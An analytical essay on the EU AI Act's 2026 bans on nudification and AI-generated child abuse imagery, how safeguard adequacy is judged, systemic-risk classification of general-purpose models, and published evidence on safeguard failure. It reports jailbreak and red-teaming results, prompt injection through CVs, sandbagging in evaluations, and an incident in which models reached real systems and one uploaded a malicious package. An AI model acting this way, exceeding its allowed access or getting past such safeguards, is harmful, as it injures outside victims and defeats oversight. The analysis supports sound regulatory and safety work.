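In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained image-editing features. Users then created an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and shared them directly on X, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under two existing laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation.

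X announced changes to reduce the spread of the images. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* cites Politico reporting that the changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. Leaving that route to the model open limited what the changes could achieve.

Members of the European Parliament called for the AI Act to ban AI-generated non-consensual sexual images. By 20 January 2026, the EU's tech chief had said that the Act could include such a ban (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*). The Commission had proposed the amending regulation in November 2025, before the scandal, so Parliament and the Council added the bans during negotiations.

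Supporters argued that existing law acted too late. Before the amendment, EU law dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a gap and a chance to close it with the amending regulation. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, strongly supported the addition, noting that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms and that national criminal laws vary widely. A ban in the AI Act would hold the companies that provide the tools responsible. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

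### What the bans cover

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Under Recital 12 of the amending regulation, realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, regardless of the setting. A realistic nude of a real politician would therefore count even if it were set on the moon, but a cartoon would not. The ban does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as adjusting the brightness.

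A safeguard cannot easily establish consent, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. A provider that intends its system to make nude images of real people therefore needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent. A provider of an ordinary photo editor can avoid the problem by blocking all realistic nudes of real people, although this also blocks some lawful uses.

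Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material whether or not it shows a real child, and consent is irrelevant. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, an association of internet hotlines, notes that generative AI can produce realistic material that is not derived from any existing photograph or video of a child. A safeguard that only recognises photographs of real people would miss this material.

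The second ban has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, for example for police work. Recital 13 also mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Providers need such tests to check whether their safeguards work, but the legal position may differ between member states. The recital has no matching passage on intimate images of adults, for which testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers.

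### Two ways for a provider to break the bans

Article 5(1a) sets out when selling such a system is illegal. The simplest case is a system whose intended purpose is to generate the banned material. An app that its maker advertises for undressing classmates is illegal even if a filter blocks some requests.

A system with a purpose other than producing the banned output is illegal only if it meets two conditions. First, its design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions must make that output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A single image that nobody can reproduce would not be enough. Second, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

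This is close to the distinction between risk before and after safeguards. The first condition roughly concerns what the system would do without safeguards, and the second concerns which safeguards the provider has put in place. The two overlap when a safeguard changes the model itself. Suppose a provider removes all nudity from the training data and the resulting model cannot draw a convincing naked body. The provider could argue that the banned output is not foreseeable, so the system needs no further filter. It could also cite the data cleaning as its safeguard, since Recital 12 lists it as one. It would probably succeed on either argument, provided that users cannot easily restore the missing ability.

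Users' predictable misuse can therefore make an image generator illegal, whereas under Annex III predictable misuse does not make a system high-risk.

Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on its purpose in using the system. A marketing agency breaks the ban if it gets past a good filter to digitally undress a celebrity, but not if it makes ordinary advertisements with a badly protected generator or produces a nude by accident. Article 3(4) excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity from the definition of deployer, so Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for the prohibited purpose is too broad. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph may commit a crime under national law but is not a deployer under the Act. To prevent such private misuse, the Act relies mainly on the provider's safeguards.

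### What makes safeguards adequate

Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation gives the law's fullest explanation of adequate safeguards. Preventive measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, taking into account known and foreseeable misuse. "Demonstrably" means that a provider needs test results, because a list of installed filters does not show that they work.

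The recital is slightly more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output. The article prevails, but a filter can be reliable without being perfect, so a provider can probably comply even if a few images get through. Neither text sets a maximum number.

Suppose users ask a photo editor 10,000 times a month to undress a real person, and a filter stops 99% of the requests. The editor still produces 100 illegal images a month. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one image, so the output is fairly reproducible even though a 99% catch rate sounds high.

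The provider could improve the filter until it stops 99.99% of requests, which would cut the monthly total to one and the persistent user's chance to about 1%. Or it could keep the 99% filter and suspend any account after three blocked requests, which would cut the chance of success per account to about 3%. Suspending accounts is probably cheaper, but users can open new ones, and some will learn from each refusal how to word the next request. An authority that looked only at the filter's catch rate would miss both the benefit of the suspensions and the ways around them.

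The standard will rise with the state of the art, as it does for acceptable risk under Article 9. A provider that doesn't adopt a better method would have to show that the method is unreasonable for its kind of system.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans on the day the bans took effect. According to its press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the guidelines complement its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices and set out how the bans apply. The consultation on the draft is open until 8 January 2027.

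### Circumvention and downloadable models

To be adequate under Recital 12, safeguards must account for circumvention that is reasonably foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification. A provider therefore cannot blame every failure on users who deliberately bypass them. For example, a user might get a nude by calling it a study for a life-drawing class, which only changes the wording of the request. Providers know about such tricks, so a filter that routinely failed to stop them would probably be inadequate. But a user who retrains the model on thousands of pornographic pictures has modified it significantly, and the provider would then have a good defence.

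Models whose weights anyone can download fall between these cases. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's servers. Suppose a provider publishes an image generator with a separate output filter that users can disable by deleting one line of code. The amending regulation does not define "significant technical modification", but deleting one line does not seem to qualify. If it does not, the provider of a downloadable system cannot rely on a detachable filter and must build protection into the model, for example by cleaning the training data.

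Retraining is harder to classify. A small add-on file that enables a model to generate nudes may have taken its author days to make, but others can install it in a minute. One could measure the modification by the effort of making the file or by the effort of using it. Measuring by the user's effort would protect victims better, but it would hold the provider responsible for other people's engineering. The recital refers to foreseeable circumvention, so a provider that knew such files were common for its earlier models would be in a weaker position than one whose model was the first of its kind.

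An open-source licence is not a defence in itself, because Article 2(12) exempts many free and open-source systems from the Act but not those that fall under Article 5.

### Correcting misuse after release

Under the second condition, the provider must have safeguards both to prevent misuse and to correct misuse that is observed or reported. A provider with an excellent filter but no way to receive complaints could therefore still break the ban. The Commission's draft passage on election chatbots does not include a duty to correct misuse.

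The extent of this duty depends on how the provider distributes the system. For a provider that runs its system through a website or platform, Recital 12 of the EU's amending regulation mentions ways to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy and data protection law. A provider that has released its model's weights could publish a corrected version, warn the sites that host the old one and fix the problem in its next model.

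The law sets no deadline for correction, but a provider that repairs its filter within a day is in a much better position than one that waits two months.

The ban also raises a problem of timing. It applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a system available for the first time. Whether a provider corrects misuse becomes clear only later. An authority could say that a provider breaks the ban by launching a system without any process for correcting misuse. It is less clear what happens if the provider had a good process at launch and later stopped using it. Because the article containing the ban expressly requires observed misuse to be corrected, reading it as a continuing duty makes better sense of the text, particularly for an online service that the provider keeps updating.

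The provider would probably have failed this test for Grok as it was in January 2026. By then the output was plainly foreseeable and reproducible, and the built-in assistant could still produce it after X's correction. However, the bans do not apply to that period. If a similar case arose now, the AI Office would handle it, because Grok is part of a very large online platform.

### The tier of a lawful image generator

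Adequate safeguards keep a general image generator out of the prohibited tier. Its tier among lawful systems depends instead on what it does and what its provider intends it for.

| System | Under the new bans | Duties if lawful |
|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people without their consent | Banned because of its purpose | None, since it cannot be sold |
| General image generator that readily undresses real people, without adequate safeguards | Banned | None, since it cannot be sold |
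| The same generator with adequate safeguards | Lawful | Transparency duties, such as marking output as artificial |
| An assistant that includes the protected generator and that its provider also markets for ranking job applicants | Lawful | High-risk duties as well as transparency duties |

An even better filter would not remove the third system's transparency duties. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for marking output also ended on 2 December, so providers of generators on the market before August now have to meet both sets of rules. The fourth system's nudity filter has no bearing on the recruitment function that makes the assistant high-risk.

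The bans are therefore a weaker argument than they may seem for moving a hiring tool with good safeguards into a lower tier. Safeguards here determine whether the provider may sell the product at all, and they do not reduce its other duties. The harm is also easier to observe, because a tester can usually see whether a picture shows a named person naked, while an unfair score for one applicant may be visible only in a comparison with many others. Still, the legislature has shown that it is willing to let a legal category depend on an open-ended judgment about safeguards, made first by the provider and later by an authority.

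### Safeguards under the bans on manipulation and exploitation

Safeguards can also affect whether two older bans apply, although the text of those bans doesn't mention them. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

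Safeguards can affect the last element, significant harm. Suppose a companion chatbot presses lonely teenagers to keep buying virtual gifts. A spending cap of €10 a month could keep the financial harm from becoming significant. The cap would not prevent psychological harm, so the chatbot could still fall under the ban if its pressure made users seriously unwell.

In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these and the other original bans. The Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against prohibited behaviour and misuse that they can reasonably foresee, as far as this is feasible and proportionate, and to rule out prohibited uses in their terms. The new bans take a similar approach, but the legislature wrote their safeguards test into the article itself in 2026, whereas the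 2025 guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of articles that do not mention safeguards.

The provider of a general image generator complies with the new bans if its safeguards are adequate, even if they occasionally fail to block an image. Under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, a provider whose safeguards match the state of the art could still break the law if significant harm remained reasonably likely. A chatbot with no safeguards is lawful under that ban if it does not exploit anyone.

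### Objections to the standard

Providers can object that the new test is too vague for such a serious penalty. "Reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" are matters of degree, and the maximum fine is the highest in the Act, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €2.8 million. Jarovsky notes that small mid-caps do not get this relief for the new bans, so one with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of €35 million. A cautious provider may respond by also blocking lawful material, such as medical images or the work of artists who use consenting models.

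Recital 14 of the amending regulation treats the same flexible wording as a protection for providers. It acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and justifies this partly because providers of general systems need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. A fixed failure rate would be clearer, but it would have to suit both a hosted service with millions of users and a small downloadable model, and it would soon be out of date.

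Companies can already turn part of the standard into engineering tasks. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a newsletter from the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that the ban covers general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards as well as purpose-built apps. It advises providers of these generators to prioritise training-data filtering and classifiers for both input and output. These measures closely match the list in Recital 12. The advice doesn't specify how well they must work, and the objection is strongest on that point. A generator with no filter clearly fails, and one with several tested layers of safeguards and a quick response to complaints very probably passes. For those in between, a common test method would give providers more certainty without setting one failure rate for everyone.

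Others object that the rules are too narrow. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in Parliament.

That figure is a broad measure of exposure. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two members had pages on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a named person's biography or portrait. At least nine of the 50 were counted only because of leftover search records, some of which may never have led to an image. The audit predates the bans, so it cannot show whether they work.

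Any test based on safeguards has a limit. Shultz and colleagues find that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, whose operators are unlikely to improve their filters to satisfy an EU authority. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have duties too. The European Commission has started with distribution. On 2 December, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

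Shultz and colleagues also want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. In principle, the bans already cover downloadable AI systems. But a developer that publishes only a model's weights, with no interface or other software, could argue that it has released a model rather than a system, and that whoever builds an app around the model is the system's provider. If that argument succeeded, the ban would not apply to the company best placed to clean the training data, and the app's builder would be responsible for safeguards that it may be able to add only from outside the model.

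## General-purpose models are classified by capability

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models can apply to a developer that publishes only a model's weights, even though the bans on sexual imagery may not. The chapter classifies the most capable models as models with systemic risk and gives their providers extra duties. In the European Commission's view, safeguards cannot keep a model out of this category, but they matter later, when the provider decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

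Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. One example is the risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

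Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

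### How a model enters the category

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

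The 2026 amendments did not change that figure, although Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

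The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the training computation before the main training run begins. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists, when its filters and refusal training are at most planned.

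The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if it was trained with less computation. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under *Article 52*, the provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

None of the criteria in Annex XIII concerns safeguards as such, but limiting who may use a model could reduce its reach. If the Commission had designated a model mainly because thousands of businesses used it, a provider that then restricted access to a few vetted customers would have a new reason to request reassessment. How much weight reach deserves is unsettled, and was the subject of one of six studies from the EU's Joint Research Centre described in MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization,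 risk evaluation* (2025).

### Contesting the classification

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission distinguishes two such arguments.

The first argument a provider can make is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities even though its training crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also recommends including details such as the model's size and how the provider curated the training data. This argument should become easier to make over time, because the Commission measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced current models. A model that only just crosses the threshold may now be much less capable than those models.

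The second argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but still poses no systemic risk. Paragraph 40 of the guidelines bars providers from basing this argument on safeguards, whether existing or planned. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards "still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". Providers can instead count them towards their duty to reduce those risks under Article 55(1).

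The definition of systemic risk supports the Commission's position, because it ties the risk to capabilities. A provider could object that the wording of Article 52(2) is broader. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it is arguably one of the model's "specific characteristics", and the foreseeable effects of a model are less harmful if it reliably refuses to help with weapons. But a provider that escaped the category because of its safeguards would also escape the duty to keep testing them. The same circularity arises for high-risk systems under Article 9.

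Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, these are not binding. But they matter more in practice, because the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models and decides whether to accept a provider's arguments.

Data cleaning is the hardest safeguard to classify because it can reduce a model's capabilities rather than only block their use. For example, if a provider removes virology papers from the training data, the model may never learn the subject. That would still rarely keep the model out of the systemic-risk category, because the test compares it with the most advanced models, and a model that is weak in virology may match them at programming, mathematics and hacking.

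Contesting the classification does not delay the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

### From capability to acceptable risk

Safeguards become relevant once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet its duties on systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

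A provider that signs the Code first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines internal risk tiers, which are unrelated to the Act's legal tiers. The provider's tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier requires.

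Next, the provider tests what the model can do. The Code requires the provider to draw out the model's full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and to do so with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. A model's refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen is therefore not evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The provider must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests.

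The provider also tests its safeguards, including against people who try to defeat them. The more its decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be. Its report to the AI Office must compare the risk from the safeguarded model to the risk from the fully elicited model, which is close to comparing residual and inherent risk. Outside evaluators should normally receive both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, so they do not have to estimate the unprotected risk from a protected product.

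Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its capabilities, and safeguards that users bypass or switch off. Suppose a provider expects 1,000 requests a year for help with a dangerous pathogen and decides to accept at most 20 harmful answers. A filter that stops 99% of the requests lets 10 through, which is within the limit. But if new ways to bypass the filter could plausibly lower its success rate to 95%, 50 would get through. A provider that allowed for this would have to improve the filter or restrict access before release.

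The model's risk tier would normally stay the same throughout this example, because its capabilities do not change. The Code lets providers include risk estimates in the definition of a tier, so a provider could try to make the tier depend on its safeguards. That would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to describe which safeguards each tier needs, because the provider has to determine the tier first.

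If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may have to keep the model off the market or withdraw it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set their own level of acceptable risk but must fix their criteria in advance. Article 9 is similar, and in both cases a provider could set a lenient limit.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

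The Code reduces some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The reference model must have completed the full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know that model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

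- It creates no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the two, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the Opus assessment for Sonnet.

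Safeguards can only count against a model here. Sonnet could lose the lighter treatment if its safeguards were materially weaker than those of Opus. A better filter would not secure that treatment for a more capable successor to Opus, because the successor's higher benchmark scores would normally disqualify it.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this relief can exempt the provider from having independent evaluators test the model, but it does not remove the model from the systemic-risk category. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

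### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

AI developers had written frameworks of this kind before the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks and notes that legislation now uses them as a point of reference. OpenAI's framework is a useful example because the company once let safeguards lower a model's risk score and then stopped.

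The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta released in December 2023, covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigation. It could deploy a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or lower in every area, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore release a model rated high for biological threats before mitigation if safeguards lowered that rating to medium. A high score before mitigation also called for stronger protection against theft.

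OpenAI replaced this system in its second version, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 15 April 2025. That version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and no score after mitigation. A model that reaches the High threshold in biology keeps that label whatever safeguards OpenAI adds. The company may release it once an internal review finds that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development for a model at the Critical threshold.

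The same model with the same filter might be released under either version. But under the first, "medium" after mitigation could describe a model that contained little information about pathogens or one that contained a great deal and had a good filter. If the filter fails, only the model with more information becomes dangerous. The later version gives the two models different labels.

It also provides less information than the 2023 scores, which placed the remaining risk on a rough scale and showed how much OpenAI thought its safeguards had achieved. "Sufficiently minimise" is a yes-or-no judgment. The Code's comparison of risk with and without safeguards preserves more of this information, but in a report to the AI Office rather than in the model's category.

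### The case for classifying by capability alone

One good reason to leave safeguards out of the classification is that the Commission needs to know which models to supervise before they reach the market, when providers may not have finished the safeguards. Providers can estimate training computation in advance, and it never falls because it is cumulative, whereas a provider can quickly weaken a filter.

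Safeguards also vary between versions of a model. A company might sell one version with strict refusals to the public and another with fewer restrictions to security researchers. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model throughout its life. If classification depended on safeguards, the Commission would have to classify each version separately and reassess it after every update.

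The argument for ignoring safeguards is strongest for downloadable models, since users can remove the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues require safeguards to suit how a provider distributes its model. Removal is a weaker reason to ignore safeguards when a model stays on the provider's servers, though its weights could still be stolen.

However, capability is less fixed than this case suggests. The same model can do more with better tools, longer computation or further training, so the Code's safety margin allows for later improvements. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less of it. The presumption is best understood as a way to decide which models to examine. Developers can contest it when it wrongly includes a model, and the Commission can designate models that it misses.

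The rules also place careful and careless providers in the same category. This is less objectionable here than for hiring software, because the duties consist mainly of assessing and reducing risk, and a careful provider will already have done much of that work. The European Commission also expects the duties to affect only a small number of providers, though that number will be harder to keep small if tens of models pass an outdated threshold.

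The Commission still relies on what companies tell it when it classifies models by capability. Uuk reports that civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 to warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Claims about computation should be easier to check, because an authority can compare them with hardware records. To check a claim that a filter is good enough, an authority would need access to the model and people skilled at attacking it, and it would have to decide how many failures to accept.

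## How safeguards fail in practice

When an authority tests a filter, it learns how often the filter fails on the test requests. In real use, the failure rate also depends on who makes the requests, how often they try, which version of the product they use and what the provider has changed since the test. Published evidence usually covers only one or two of these factors at a time.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Why real use may differ |
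|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of test requests | The share of those requests that get through | Users ask other things, and attackers adapt |
| Attack by skilled testers | Whether a way past the safeguard exists, and how long it takes to find | Few users are as skilled or persistent |
| Logs of real use | Failures that the provider noticed | Nobody has counted the ones it missed |
| Experiment with human reviewers | How often people correct known errors | Staff may have less time than participants, or more at stake |

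Most of this evidence comes from general-purpose chatbots and AI agents. It applies to a hiring tool mainly by analogy, although some of the research on human reviewers deals with hiring directly.

### Deliberate circumvention

Some users deliberately try to defeat safeguards. Their most powerful tool is a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules rather than a trick that works for one request. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

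Finding a jailbreak now takes experts more hours, which is progress, but those hours don't measure how often safeguards fail. The extra effort should deter casual users, but it does less to stop someone who copies a technique that an expert has already found and shared. Automation may also reduce the effort again. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

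In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters that screen both the requests sent to Anthropic's model Claude and its answers. Of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

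The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but a modest number of people still got past them within days. The block rate is the better guide for frequent, minor misuse, but the fact that people got through matters more if a single success could be catastrophic.

The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that skilled attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a test that allowed one attempt per attacker would make the same safeguards look much stronger.

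Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an AI system reads, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might put instructions in a CV. Models also appear to be improving at resisting these attacks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Such benchmarks compare how well models resist a given set of attacks, but they cannot be used to predict how many applicants will try or what methods they will use next.

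Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from scams to biological misuse. These cases show that abuse detection catches some offenders whom other safeguards did not deter. They do not provide a failure rate, because the company cannot count the operations it missed.

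### Repeated tries, languages and long conversations

A system can also fail when nobody is attacking it, because it handles similar requests differently. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), using questions that most people find easy. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers collected six answers to each question from 18 models.

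The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

This test measures general ability, so it offers only an analogy for safeguards. Its questions are also unusually hard for AI, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model got wrong during development.

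If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their errors cluster on particular questions. A filter with the same pattern would stop most kinds of request almost every time but repeatedly let a few kinds through. Its average failure rate would not show this, and a provider would discover it only by repeating requests and varying their wording.

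Performance can also depend on the user's language. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study of 151,872 answers that seven AI services gave to questions about the US midterm elections. The researchers took the questions from popular Google searches and, in three states, also asked four of them in Spanish. For voting questions, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

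Spanish speakers went without an answer more than twice as often as English speakers, and a provider that tested only in English would have missed the difference. The Spanish figure is not purely a safeguard failure, because a refusal can protect a voter from a wrong answer.

Long conversations are a particular problem for the companion chatbot that shows a helpline number when a user mentions suicide. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. The chatbot might suggest a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

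Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. On a separate set of long conversations, the company estimated reliability at over 95%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate across all ChatGPT use should be lower. The number of people affected could still be large because so many people use ChatGPT.

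### A safeguard missing from one route of access

Providers often offer the same model through several channels, such as a website, a phone app and an interface for software developers. A safeguard may apply to only some of them. For instance, X's changes to Grok did not cover people who used its built-in assistant.

Gardner reports that in the election study's October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

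NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that Anthropic offered a partial explanation for Claude's error rate in a nonprofit's study. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on Claude's website. If so, inactive safeguards do not explain much of the error rate.

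Anthropic's explanation matters even if it does not account for these errors, because companies that build products on a general-purpose model usually access it through a developer interface. A company that builds a hiring tool this way cannot assume that test results for the provider's own chatbot apply to its product.

A small unprotected route can account for most of a safeguard's failures. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in a provider's app but is absent from its developer interface, which receives 2% of all harmful requests. The overall failure rate is then almost 3%, about three times the rate in the app, and two thirds of the failures come through the interface. Attackers who learned of the gap would switch to the interface, which would raise the overall rate further.

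### Misconfiguration

A safeguard that is part of the design can also fail because somebody set up the system incorrectly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

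Isolation from the internet was the main safeguard in these tests. The models ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic includes in its released products, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. When the isolation failed, the model's own behaviour was the only remaining protection for real victims. One model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

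The incidents also show that failures are hard to count afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and missed the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The second search found no further cases of similar severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic. It does not give a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts did not involve a model with both instructions to attack something and an open connection. A rate calculated from these figures would make the isolation look almost perfect, although it failed completely in these tests.

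Anthropic also checked which other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three. A classifier that screens its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. These results are encouraging for layered protection, but the company obtained them after it knew what to look for.

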